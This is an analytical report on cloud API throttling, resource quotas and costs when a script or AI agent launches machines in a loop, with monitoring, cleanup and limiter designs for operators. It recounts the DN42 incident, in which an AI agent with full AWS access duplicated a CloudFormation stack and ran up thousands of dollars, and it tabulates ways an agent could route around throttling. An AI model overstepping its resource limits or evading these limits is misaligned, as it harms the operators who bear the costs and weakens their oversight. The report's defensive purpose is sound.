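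EC2's default launch limits allow 5 + 2t machines in t seconds with one machine per call, and 1,000 + 2t with large batches.

| Time | One machine per call | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 125 | 1,120 |
| 15 minutes | 1,805 | 2,800 |
| 1 hour | 7,205 | 8,200 |
| 24 hours | 172,805 | 173,800 |

A loop that batches its requests starts 995 more machines than one that doesn't, however long they run. Its total is nine times as large after a minute but less than 1% larger after a day. Batching also avoids a wait of over eight minutes for the first 1,000 machines.

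AWS's command-line manual page, *run-instances*, advises customers to split large requests, for example into five calls for 100 machines each instead of one for 500, because smaller batches launch faster. A loop that follows this advice needs ten calls to request 1,000 machines. The request bucket allows five calls at once, and its refills allow the other five within three seconds.

### When the loop is too slow to be throttled

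Suppose a loop has c workers, each launching one machine at a time, and each worker takes L seconds from one launch call to the next. Together they attempt c / L launches a second. EC2 throttles them over the long run only if

c / L > 2

A single worker that takes more than half a second per launch therefore never reaches the limit. At one second per launch, it starts 3,600 machines in an hour. At 0.2 seconds, it would start 18,000, but EC2 limits it to 7,205.

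If a script sends each launch request as soon as EC2 responds to the previous one, L is mostly EC2's response time. Many scripts also wait for the new machine to become usable, which takes far longer. In *An Empirical Analysis of VM Startup Times in Public IaaS Clouds*, Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) collected more than 300,000 startup times from each of AWS and Google Cloud during 2020, measured from the API request to the first successful remote login. A new Linux machine took an average of 55.9 seconds on AWS and 124.1 seconds on Google Cloud.

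Two software teams have published shorter times for parts of the process. Lee, in *Why Starting a Fresh EC2 Instance and Running Python with Meadowrun*, describes a run in which AWS took about 15 seconds to report a machine as running, and the team could log in 34 seconds later. Depot, a company that speeds up software builds, gives a time of about 40 seconds from launch to a working application in its article *Making EC2 boot time 8x faster*.

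| What each worker waits for | Seconds per launch | Launches per worker per hour | Workers needed to reach 2 launches a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS reports the machine as running (Lee) | 15 | 240 | 30 |
| The application works (Depot) | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| Login to a Linux machine (Hao and colleagues) | 55.9 | 64 | 112 |
| Login to a Windows machine (Hao and colleagues) | 89.7 | 40 | 180 |

A single worker that waits for a Linux login is limited by that wait rather than by EC2's call limit, and it launches less than 1% of the machines the call limit allows. Depot cut its startup time to five seconds by restarting machines it had prepared and stopped earlier, but a single worker doing that would still restart only 720 an hour, a tenth of what EC2 permits.

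Batching can bring even a slow loop up to the limit. If each call requests k machines, the workers request c × k / L machines a second, and the machine bucket eventually runs short if that rate exceeds 2. For example, one worker could request 200 machines every 55.9 seconds, assuming that a batch starts as quickly as one machine. Each call uses 200 machine tokens, and the bucket regains about 112 before the next. The first ten calls succeed, giving the loop 2,000 machines in under eight and a half minutes, and EC2 refuses the eleventh.

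### What the machines cost

The bill depends on how long each machine runs as well as on how many there are. After T hours, a loop that uses its full allowance has B + R × T machines, where B is the initial burst and R is the refill rate per hour, here 7,200. Adding up their running time gives

machine-hours = B × T + R × T² / 2

The B machines in the burst run for the whole period. The R × T machines launched later run for half of it on average, which gives the second term.

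With batches (B = 1,000), the total is 4,600 machine-hours after one hour, 16,400 after two and about 2.1 million after 24. Once the later launches outnumber the burst, doubling the time roughly quadruples the total. The 24-hour figure matters because AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day (InfoQ, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, 2026).

A cheap machine, the t3.micro, costs $0.0104 an hour in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 T3 Instances*. An expensive one, the p5.48xlarge, has eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and costs $55.04 an hour in the same Region, according to the price list in DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*.

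| Period and method | t3.micro | p5.48xlarge |
|---|---|---|
| First hour, one machine per call | $37 | $198,000 |
| First hour, large batches | $48 | $253,000 |
| First 24 hours, large batches | $22,000 | $115 million |

The same calls under the same limits cost about 5,300 times as much with the expensive machine as with the cheap one. If the loop ends after an hour, the 8,200 machines it launched in batches continue to cost $85 an hour for the cheap type or $451,000 an hour for the expensive type.

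The call limit would let a loop starting p5 machines hold 65,600 H100s after an hour, but no customer could actually get that many this way. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*, the clusters that house these machines scale up to 20,000 GPUs, or 2,500 machines, a number the loop would pass in 12.5 minutes. Buyers also struggle to get GPUs. Aran Khanna of the cloud cost company Archera describes a market in which access requires multiyear commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Ordinary processors are in demand too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*.

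A shortage of one machine type won't necessarily stop a loop. When AWS has no capacity for the type Depot wants, Depot's software switches to a similar type and tries again. A faulty loop with the same feature would keep starting machines until none of its alternative types were available.

The T² term also applies only if machines keep running. If each one shuts itself down after h hours, the number running levels off at about R × h. With ten-minute jobs, that is 1,200 machines, and a day's total falls from 2.1 million machine-hours to about 29,000. AWS charges for at least 60 seconds of running time, so a loop that starts two machines a second and deletes each as soon as it is running still costs 120 machine-hours every hour, or about $6,600 with the p5.

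A loop can spend more by buying AWS Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU machines for a fixed period and are paid for up front, than by launching machines. The bucket for these purchases holds 10 tokens and refills at 0.15 a second, so a loop could make 10 + 0.15 × 3,600 = 550 purchases in its first hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives the example of reserving four p5.48xlarge machines for 48 hours. At the US rate of $41.528 per machine-hour that AWS listed in August 2026, that purchase costs about $8,000, and 550 would cost $4.4 million. This is 17 times the first-hour cost of launching the same type in batches, even though the call limit is much stricter. The estimate again assumes that AWS has the machines and that no other limit intervenes.

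### Adding a resource quota

A resource quota changes these totals far more than throttling does. EC2 measures the quota in virtual processors (vCPUs), separately for each group of machine types. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of 5 vCPUs for standard types and 0 for the P family, which includes the p5. A t3.micro has 2 vCPUs, so an account with these defaults can run two of them, for about two cents an hour in total, and no p5 machines.

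Accounts in regular use usually have higher quotas, because AWS raises them automatically as usage grows and customers can ask for more. Suppose the quota has room for Q machines. A loop fills it in

(Q − B) / r seconds

where r is the refill rate per second. For 250 machines launched singly, that is (250 − 5) / 2 = 122.5 seconds, or about two minutes. In a batch, all 250 fit in the initial burst and there is no wait.

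*Faster nodes, smarter scaling*, from AWS, reports a benchmark in which EKS Auto Mode, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, went from nothing to 1,000 pods on 250 machines in 145 seconds, down from 254 seconds before AWS tuned the software. These times include starting both the machines and the pods, and AWS doesn't give the call limits that applied, so they don't test the formula directly. They do show that filling a quota of 250 machines within a few minutes is realistic.

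Once the quota is full, the call limit has no further effect on the bill. For any T long enough to fill the quota,

machine-hours = Q × T − (Q − B)² / (2R)

The first term is the machine-hours Q machines would use if they all started at once, and the second is the machine-hours saved by launching them gradually. With Q = 250 and single launches, throttling saves 245² / 14,400 = 4.2 machine-hours. All of this saving comes in the first two minutes, and it doesn't grow if the loop runs longer.

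| 24 hours, one machine per call | Machine-hours | Cost with t3.micro | Cost with p5.48xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call limit only | 2,073,720 | $21,600 | $114 million |
| Quota of 250 machines only | 6,000 | $62.40 | $330,240 |
| Both | 5,996 | $62.36 | $330,011 |

The quota removes 99.7% of the machine-hours that the call limit alone would allow. Adding the call limit to the quota saves only another 0.07%, worth four cents or $229.

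How well a vCPU quota limits spending depends on how well someone has chosen it. A quota that allows 250 p5.48xlarge machines is 48,000 vCPUs, and a team that has one can lose $330,000 in a day. A vCPU quota still tracks price better than a limit on API calls. A p5.48xlarge costs about 5,300 times as much as a t3.micro per launch, but only 55 times as much per vCPU, because it has 192 vCPUs.

With a very large quota, the call limit remains the tighter constraint for longer. A batching loop can launch 8,200 machines in the first hour, so a quota with room for more than that has no effect until later. For t3.micros, that means a quota above 16,400 vCPUs.

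The bound also has some weak points:

- AWS's automatic increases could raise the quota while the loop is using it. AWS doesn't explain how quickly usage leads to an increase.
- Each group of machine types has its own quota. A loop that moves on to another group when the first is full can use both.
- Machines that are still starting don't count toward the quota. Read literally, this would let a loop overshoot. In the 15 seconds Lee's machine took to start, a loop could launch about 35 machines singly, or more than 1,000 in batches. But EC2 rejects a launch that would take usage over the quota, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, so the overshoot is probably small.

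### Several Regions and accounts

A loop that can use n combinations of account and Region, each with its own limits, can launch up to n times as many machines as a loop limited to one. AWS sells reserved p5.48xlarge machines in 11 Regions. In an hour, one account using all 11 could launch 79,255 machines at one per request, or 90,200 in batches.

Quotas also add up across Regions and accounts, but filling them all takes no longer than filling one, because the loop can fill them at the same time. With room for 250 machines in each of 11 Regions, a loop can start 2,750 in the same 122.5 seconds. With five such accounts, it can start 13,750 in that time.

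Spreading calls across Regions helps only if the loop is fast enough to exceed the limit in one Region. Using every refill in 11 Regions takes 22 single launches a second. A worker that launches one machine every 56 seconds starts 64 an hour, wherever it sends its calls. EC2 throttles the worker that takes 0.2 seconds per launch when it uses one Region. If that worker takes turns among three Regions, it stays below the limit in each and starts all 18,000 machines in an hour.

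The total includes Regions that the customer never uses. Intruders in an AWS account often launch machines in these Regions, usually with GPUs if the aim is to mine cryptocurrency, according to Datadog's *Launching EC2 instances*. An unused Region's launch buckets are full, but its quotas are probably still at their defaults because no usage there has prompted AWS to raise them. At the defaults above, 11 unused Regions together have room for only 22 t3.micros and no p5 machines.

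### What would change these results

The totals are based on AWS's published defaults and on a loop that is the only user of a Region's launch allowance. They can be very different under other conditions.

| Changed condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| AWS raises the request bucket's refill rate to 6 a second, but not the machine bucket's | Single launches in an hour rise from 7,205 to only 8,200, because the machine bucket becomes the tighter limit |
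| AWS raises both refill rates to 6 a second | Single launches in an hour rise to 21,605, and a quota of 250 fills in 41 seconds |
| Other software in the account uses one launch token a second | The loop gets 3,605 single launches in an hour instead of 7,205 |
| Refused calls use up tokens | A loop that retries without pausing may get little beyond its first five machines |
| EC2 doesn't count fleet launches against the machine bucket | A loop that calls CreateFleet can exceed 1,000 + 2t, and the quota may be its only effective limit |
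| Other machines already use part of the quota | The loop fills the rest sooner and adds less to the bill |
| The loop gets p5 machines at DoiT's lowest listed price for spare capacity, $16.53 an hour | The first hour in batches costs $76,000 instead of $253,000 |

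## When the loop is run by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. An agent can start cloud machines by running single commands, writing and running a script, or applying a template that lists the machines it needs. It can also click through the provider's web portal, or start sub-agents that work on parts of the task in parallel. All these methods call the same control plane, so the provider's limits apply to each.

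In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) built a prototype agent for each of four ways of managing infrastructure on Azure. Each agent attempted three tasks eight times each: creating one virtual machine, creating three on the same network, and connecting three to a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them.

| Route | Average steps | Success rate |
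|---|---|---|
| Command line | 1.6 | 100% |
| Template (Terraform) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Program using Azure's SDK | 4.5 | 67% |
| Web portal | 46 | 33% |

A step is one action, such as running a piece of code or clicking a button, and the averages cover only successful attempts. The prototypes used models of the GPT-4 generation, so current agents probably fail less often. Call limits apply to API calls rather than steps, and one step may send one launch call or hundreds, because the agents that wrote code could create more machines with much the same code.

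### One command at a time

Suppose an agent takes five seconds to read a result and issue its next command. If every command launches one machine, the agent makes 0.2 launch calls a second, or 720 an hour. EC2's default allowance refills at 2 calls a second, so one agent uses a tenth of it and is never throttled. Ten such agents in one account and Region would reach the refill rate. If each agent also checks every new machine with a describe call, only half its commands are launches, and it would take twenty agents to reach that rate.

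Sub-agents that start together can be throttled even when their average rate is within the limit. If ten launch at once, EC2 refuses about half their calls, as it does at the start of a Terraform run, but retries get most of the refused calls through. On Azure, fifty agents that each make one write every five seconds could share a single identity without exceeding its steady rate of 10 writes a second.

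An agent can make up for its slow pace by requesting more machines in each command. EC2's machine bucket refills at 2 machines a second, so an agent that sends one command every five seconds can match that rate by requesting ten machines each time.

The language model's provider also limits calls, and its limit may slow a group of agents before EC2's does. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for parallel agents. By default, it allows 50 model requests a minute for Anthropic and 60 for OpenAI. If each model reply produces one launch command, the whole group can make at most one launch a second. Users can change these settings, and the launch rate can be higher if the model issues several commands in one reply.

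### Scripts and templates

An agent can avoid pausing between calls by writing a script. It spends a few seconds writing a loop, which then runs as fast as EC2 responds. At 0.2 seconds per launch, the loop attempts 5 launches a second, 25 times the agent's pace when it makes each call itself. EC2 throttles the loop to 2 launches a second.

An agent that creates machines with a script also stops checking the results while the script runs. If it typed each command itself, it would see the identifier of every new machine and could notice that it had enough. The script makes that check only if the agent wrote it in.

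AWS recommends adaptive retry mode for high-volume AI workloads. This suits a long-running launch script, but it does little for an agent that runs single commands, because the mode's rate limiter belongs to one client object and each run of the command-line tool presumably creates a new client.

An agent that uses a template leaves the API calls to a tool such as Terraform or CloudFormation, AWS's own template service. AWS offers a server that connects AI assistants to CloudFormation and a related tool so they can search documentation, validate templates and troubleshoot. Like Terraform, CloudFormation stops once the machines specified in the template exist. It tracks each deployment, called a stack, by name, so applying an unchanged template to an existing stack adds nothing. But applying it under a new name creates a second copy of everything in it.

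### The DN42 case

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up a large AWS bill, partly by duplicating a stack. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent's user wanted it to join and index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practice the technology behind the internet's backbone. On May 9 the agent, under the user name JertLinc3522, posted a request there asking an administrator to register it, because it said its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories. It set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The participants told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

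The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines for the scan, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of network capacity, plus load balancers and other services. It then repeatedly reapplied its CloudFormation template, which duplicated the stack. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 participants estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have run the scan.

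InfoQ doesn't report how many times the agent reapplied the template. By a rough count, deploying one copy takes at most five launch calls, which EC2's request bucket allows in a single burst. The bucket then refills in two and a half seconds, almost certainly less time than the agent needed to deploy another copy.

The bill gives a rough ceiling on the number of launches. At an assumed rate of about $2 an hour for each machine, five machines would cost $240 a day, so either there were many more copies of the template or most of the money went on other things. Lan Tian also writes about wasted outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for separately. At that rate, if the whole bill had paid for machines that ran for 24 hours, it would have covered about 136 of them, or 27 copies of the template. EC2's default limit allows that many single launches in just over a minute. Even if each machine had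 run for only an hour, the bill would cover about 3,300 launches, less than 2% of what the limit allows in a day.

Throttling was therefore almost certainly irrelevant, though this is inferred from the bill and the published limits without a record of the agent's calls. The resource quota mattered more. Each copy of the template uses 240 virtual processors, but AWS's default quota for this group of machine types is 5, so someone, or AWS's automatic increases, must have raised the account's quota well before the agent started.

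### What the model sees of a refused launch

By default, AWS's command-line tool attempts a launch up to three times before reporting a refusal. If a retry succeeds, the only sign of the refusal is a delay of up to three seconds, so the model has little reason to slow down.

If all three attempts fail, the agent receives a RequestLimitExceeded error. By the time it issues its next command five seconds later, EC2's request bucket is full again, provided nobody else is using it. The model's slowness therefore works as a backoff, and repeating the command will succeed. On Google Cloud, where a quota can take a minute to reset, an agent that repeats the command every five seconds could be refused about a dozen times first. Like a simple script, a model might also misclassify Google's 403 status as a permission problem and stop.

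The software around the model may add its own retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several agent frameworks that do this, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If the tool is AWS's command line, with three attempts per run, the four runs can produce 12 calls to EC2 for one requested launch.

An agent can also lose track of what it has done after a long run of failures. The test software in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries rate-limited calls up to eight times and deletes the oldest messages when a conversation grows too long for the model. Conversations in that benchmark grew too long mostly because a model kept trying the same tool without success. An agent launching machines under similar software could lose the record of machines it had already started.

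Terraform hides refusals for much longer, because its AWS plugin can retry a single launch for about an hour. If the agent's software cuts off commands after, say, ten minutes, the model receives a timeout instead of a throttling error. Repeating the command is then riskier, because a launch may have gone through just before the cutoff.

Models don't always handle that uncertainty well. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites a study called *Limbo* in which some operations completed only after they had appeared to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the operation in 65% of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. *RetryBench*'s own tests covered software tasks such as filing an issue, and the prompt guaranteed that a retry with the original key would not create a duplicate. With that guarantee, GPT-5.6 Sol reused the right key every time. EC2 offers a similar guarantee for launches, but only if the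 agent attached a token to the first call.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, that one agent's session can fail because another agent has triggered a rate limit, and that the failure may look relevant to the first agent's own task. A sub-agent refused on its first launch might therefore change a request that was already correct.

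An agent that recognizes throttling has several options, with very different effects on the number of machines:

| Response | Effect under EC2's default limits |
|---|---|
| Wait and repeat the call | Launches continue at up to 2 a second |
| Ask for more machines per call | Up to 1,000 machines at once, if the machine bucket is full |
| Move to another Region | A new pair of launch buckets |
| Switch to fleets or Auto Scaling groups | Possibly no limit on machines except the resource quota |
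| Stop and tell the user | The loop ends |

An ordinary script can only do what its author planned for, but an agent can look up how the limits work and choose a way around them. It can do this without intending to evade a safeguard, since an agent with a deadline may treat a refusal in one Region as an ordinary obstacle.

### How agents respond to rate-limit errors in tests

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested AI agents on rate-limit errors separately from other faults. The agents used simulated tools to book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and place orders. They completed 93.75% of tasks when the only faults were rate-limit errors, compared with 98.75% when the only faults were timeouts. Gupta found that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying.

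The gap is small, however, at 75 successes in 80 runs against 79 in 80. Gupta's software also injected errors at random, regardless of the agent's speed, so an immediate retry was as likely to work as a delayed one. The test therefore shows whether agents retry, but not whether they learn to wait.

Woo and colleagues found a stronger tendency not to retry. They gave six open models 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, and counted rate limits and dropped connections as temporary errors. After such an error, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. When the researchers moved the same error from the tool's output to a separate note, those five models almost always responded correctly. A model's response to a refusal may therefore depend on where the agent's software puts the message.

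In a later test on a public benchmark, Woo and colleagues added a note saying that the failure was temporary and a retry should work. Qwen3-8B's success rate on tasks with temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. The leading models of 2026 are far larger and may not need such a note.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, by injecting one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks. The fault closest to throttling was a timeout. Agents recognized it as a problem in 91.6% of trials, and it had no clear effect on how often they reached the right result. After the timeout, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but sent three identical calls in only 1.1%.

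Those repeated calls are weak evidence of runaway loops. Some tasks need the same tool several times, and Kraishan didn't measure how often agents repeated calls without a fault. The timeout occurred only once per trial, whereas a cloud API can refuse call after call from a throttled account. Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with their ordinary counterparts. Across all types of fault, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often but were no more likely to recover.

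Retry code seems to help more than a larger model does. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) added retries to the weakest of five agents, which raised that agent's success rate on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,350 trials with two sizes of the same open model. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. The evidence suggested, but did not establish, that the choice of agent framework mattered more than model size. These trials provide little evidence about throttling, because less than 1% of the faults in their mix were temporary ones that cleared by themselves.

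None of these experiments tested what an agent does when a cloud provider throttles its launch calls, or whether agents write sound retry code into their own launch scripts. Li and colleagues sent real management calls to Azure, but in a fixed sequence of six, and the one refusal came from two changes to the same network, not from a call limit. EC2's refusals also differ from injected faults because they depend on how fast the whole account is calling and stop when it slows down. A suitable test would run several agents in one account with a small launch bucket and count the machines each had started an hour later. AWS has released a benchmark, AWS-bench, that runs agents against real AWS accounts, according to *Episode 40*, an online episode on benchmarking AI infrastructure. It could provide a setting for such a test.

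## Using call limits to stop a loop, and their effect on cleanup

A call limit gives the people who run the account some time to stop a loop that keeps retrying, but it doesn't stop the loop itself. How much that helps depends on how soon they notice the loop.

They can learn of a loop from a log of API calls or from the bill. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, typically delivers a record within about five minutes of the call, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The delay averaged about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours.

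Billing data can lag by up to a day. AWS updates Budgets, its tool for tracking spending against a set amount, at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. The table shows how many machines a loop can start under EC2's default limits before each kind of warning arrives.

| Warning | Delay | One machine per call | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call log, average | 2.5 minutes | 305 | 1,300 |
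| Call log, almost always | 5 minutes | 605 | 1,600 |
| Budgets, slow update | 12 hours | 86,405 | 87,400 |
| Billing data, slowest normal case | 24 hours | 172,805 | 173,800 |

The delay can be longer still. A fault held up AWS's cost data for almost four days in March 2024, according to the cost-monitoring company Anodot (2024).

Someone also has to read the warning and act on it. If that takes ten minutes, the loop starts another 1,200 machines. Without the call limit, a loop that takes 0.2 seconds per launch would start 3,000 in that time.

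In an account with a small resource quota, the loop may finish launching machines before anyone learns of it. It fills a quota of 250 machines in about two minutes, which is shorter than the call log's average delay. A fast warning still saves money because the machines run for less time. If the responders delete 250 p5.48xlarge machines 15 minutes after the loop starts, the bill is about $3,200, compared with $330,000 after a day.

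InfoQ recommends setting up alerts on launch calls, AI model calls and new CloudFormation stacks before giving an agent its first credential. An alert on RunInstances alone could miss a loop that creates fleets or enlarges Auto Scaling groups, so those calls need alerts too.

The alerts should also cover Regions the customer doesn't use. Cox found that nearly every record in a quiet Region took the full five minutes to arrive. CloudTrail seems to start a five-minute timer at the first call and deliver everything it has collected when the timer ends. A loop's first launch in a quiet Region starts that timer, so its record takes the full five minutes, while in a busy Region the timer may already be close to ending.

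### Alarms on throttling errors

Throttling errors can reveal a loop. Once a customer has EC2's call metrics enabled, AWS sends them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, every minute, so an alarm on the count of RequestLimitExceeded errors can go off sooner than one based on call logs. Google Cloud supplies a query that customers can use to search their logs for Compute Engine errors with status 403 and the message "Rate Limit Exceeded".

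Ordinary deployments cause these errors too. A script that requests 20 machines one at a time and retries every second gets about 64 refusals, all within eight seconds. A loop that attempts ten launches a second gets about 480 refusals a minute for as long as it runs. An alarm that fires only after refusals in three consecutive minutes would go off for the loop but not for the deployment. The loop would launch about 360 more machines during that wait.

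Retries can hide throttling from anyone who looks only at final errors. Karpenter publishes a count of retries per request and recommends watching it as an early sign of throttling.

The alarm does not go off if a loop stays under the limit. For example, a worker that launches 64 machines an hour could add 1,500 in a day without one throttling error.

Counting successful launches with CloudWatch's metric for successful calls closes part of this gap. An alarm set at 20 launches an hour would catch that worker in about 19 minutes. But the metric counts calls, not machines, so a single call that launches 1,000 machines adds only one. It also leaves out calls that AWS services make for the customer, such as launches by an Auto Scaling group. Counting the machines that exist would cover all of these cases.

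A fixed threshold is hard to choose for an account whose normal use varies. CloudWatch can model the hourly, daily and weekly patterns of a usage metric and flag values outside them, as AWS suggests for call usage. This suits a company that launches 200 machines every Monday morning and almost none at night. It is less useful for a new agent with no history.

### When the loop uses up other people's calls

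On EC2, the loop and the people trying to stop it share the account's request buckets. Suppose the loop makes 95 DescribeInstances calls a second and a monitoring tool makes five. The bucket refills at 20 tokens a second, so if the calls arrive in random order, about one in five succeeds. The monitoring tool gets about one answer a second instead of five. Even if it tries each request three times, about half its requests fail.

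Throttling affects only calls of the same type as the loop's, and responders can still use the web console, whose reads have a separate limit. But a loop that uses up the launch allowance leaves little for anything else that launches machines, such as a Karpenter cluster replacing a failed machine. Auto Scaling groups should be less affected, because their launches don't count toward the customer's limits.

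Responders also have to work out which program is making the calls. AWS's *How can I resolve API throttling or "Rate Exceeded" errors* (2019) recommends checking CloudTrail for the user agent, a label that each program sends with its calls. The calls may not come from the suspected loop, since outside monitoring products such as Datadog and New Relic can also call AWS continuously.

Google Cloud offers less separation. Console calls share the project's quotas, so a loop that exhausts the read quota in a region can stop the console from listing the machines there. According to Google Cloud's *Capping API usage*, some of its APIs have a per-user limit, but customers can't add one to the others.

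Azure separates callers better, but not completely. Resource Manager gives each principal its own bucket, but Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* also describes throttling that counts all of a subscription's clients together. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud, the compute provider lets a subscription list its machines in each region 900 times in a burst, and 300 times a minute after that. A loop that lists every machine five times a second would use the whole steady allowance, and a responder with a different identity would be competing for it.

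### Deleting the machines

EC2 lets users delete machines faster than they can launch them. Its TerminateInstances call has a request bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 5 a second, and a machine bucket of 1,000 that refills at 20 a second. A responder can name up to 1,000 machines in one call, according to a customer's question in *ec2 throttling and batch operations*.

A batching loop can launch 8,200 machines in an hour. Deleting them in large batches takes

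(8,200 − 1,000) / 20 = 360 seconds

or six minutes. After a full day of launching, 173,800 machines take 2 hours and 24 minutes. The machine bucket for deletions refills ten times as fast as the one for launches, so each further hour of launching adds six minutes of cleanup.

A cleanup script that names one machine per call takes (8,200 − 100) / 5 = 1,620 seconds, or 27 minutes, because the request bucket becomes the tighter limit. With p5.48xlarge machines, the customer pays about $20,000 for running time during the six-minute cleanup and $100,000 during the 27-minute one. Deleting the most expensive machines first reduces both figures.

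Stopping machines rather than deleting them saves no time, because AWS gives StopInstances the same machine bucket of 1,000 and 20 a second.

These times assume the loop has ended. If it is still launching two machines a second, deletion shrinks the backlog by only 18 a second and takes 400 seconds to clear it. Even then, the loop keeps launching machines that add to the bill.

The same applies to anything that maintains a target. If an Auto Scaling group is set to 500 machines, AWS replaces any that a responder deletes. The responder has to lower the target instead, which takes one call. AWS then deletes the machines, and these deletions don't count toward the customer's call limits.

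On Google Cloud, ending the loop first is even more important, because launches and deletions use the same regional write quota. A loop that uses up the quota at the start of every minute leaves none for deletions until the next minute. Bulk inserts make this worse by letting the loop launch machines faster than individual calls can delete them. With an illustrative quota of 1,200 units a minute, a loop that requests 100 machines per call needs 82 calls, or 492 units, to launch 8,200 machines. It can do that within a minute if the resource quota allows it. Deleting the machines individually uses 8,200 units, which takes six minutes.

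| Method | Limit on deletions | Time for 8,200 machines | Limit shared with launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2, large batches | 1,000, then 20 a second | 6 minutes | No |
| EC2, one per call | 100, then 5 a second | 27 minutes | No |
| Google Cloud, one per call, 1,200 units a minute | 1,200 a minute | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Azure, one per call | 1,500, then 500 a minute | 14 minutes | No |

The Google figure does not include the limit on unfinished operations, which could slow the cleanup. The Azure figure is for one principal and is based on the compute provider's limits in Microsoft's Chinese documentation. Adding principals would hardly speed up the cleanup, since the compute provider's limit covers the whole subscription. If the responder also has to delete 8,200 network interfaces separately, the network provider's limit of 1,000 writes and deletions every five minutes extends the job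 to about 40 minutes. Creating interfaces also counts toward that limit, so a loop that is still running would delay this part of the cleanup.

### Lowering a call limit

A customer who wants a stronger brake might ask for a lower limit. AWS's page on EC2 throttling describes only increases, and Service Quotas, its general tool for changing limits, doesn't accept decreases. Classmethod's *I Tried Lowering the Overage Limit for Kiro (Enterprise Contract)* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce a spending cap on Kiro, AWS's coding assistant, from $420 to $200. Service Quotas rejected the request because the new value had to exceed the current one. A support case succeeded but took three days.

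AWS also lowers some call limits on request. For its encryption key management service, AWS's *Request quotas* tells customers to open a support case for a decrease. AWS may also lower limits on EC2 launches, but it doesn't document this. A three-day wait would be far too long during an incident, so a customer would have to ask for the decrease before giving the loop its credentials.

According to AWS, a new or little-used account may already have quotas below the published defaults. This is another reason to give an agent its own account, though the quotas may rise as the agent uses it.

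Google Cloud lets customers lower many quotas below their defaults. It calls these lower values overrides, and customers can set them in the console or through the API. Pulumi's *ConsumerQuotaOverride* (2026) documents a way to set them in code. Google doesn't offer overrides for every service, but Compute Engine's call quotas appear to be included. Prowler's instructions for testing how the security scanner handles throttling include reducing Compute Engine's quota for read requests.

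Lowering the write quota is still a poor way to stop a loop. A quota of six units a minute would allow one launch call a minute, which is 1,440 machines a day if each call launches one machine and 144,000 if each is a bulk insert of 100. The same quota would allow only six deletions a minute, so clearing 8,200 machines would take almost 23 hours unless someone raised the quota first. Google warns that caps on requests aren't designed to limit a project's total spending.

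A resource quota override would work better, because it limits the number of machines without slowing deletions. In either case, the loop's identity must not have permission to change quotas, or an agent could remove the cap.

For Azure, Microsoft's pages on Resource Manager and compute throttling describe no way for customers to lower the limits.

### A limiter the customer runs

Customers can build their own limiter and choose what it counts. It is a small service that holds the cloud credentials and launches machines for the loop:

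1. The loop asks the limiter for a number of machines.
2. The limiter checks a token bucket in which each token stands for one machine.
3. If there are enough tokens, it removes them and sends the launch call.
4. If there aren't, it refuses the request and alerts a person.

With a bucket size of B = 10 and a refill rate of r = 2 an hour, the loop can launch at most 10 + 2 × 24 = 58 machines in 24 hours, compared with 173,800 under EC2's defaults. Batching does not raise this limit, because a request for 50 machines needs 50 tokens.

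Those 58 machines would still cost about $8 if they were t3.micros and $45,000 if they were p5.48xlarges. A limiter that counts money treats the two types differently. Suppose the loop has a budget of $50 a day, and the limiter reserves the cost of each machine's planned running time. The loop could then run 200 t3.micros for 24 hours, but not one p5.48xlarge for even an hour. The limiter also has to delete each machine when its reserved time ends, or the machine will keep adding charges that the limiter hasn't counted.

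The loop still gets 48 more machines each day after that. With r = 0, it gets ten machines and then no more until a person refills the bucket. This wouldn't be a sensible default for providers to offer, but a customer can choose it for a particular agent.

The limiter needs one record of tokens that survives restarts and covers every copy of the program. If each of 15 sub-agents had its own bucket of ten tokens, together they could launch 150 machines at once. If a launch request times out, the limiter should hold that request's tokens until it has checked whether the machines exist.

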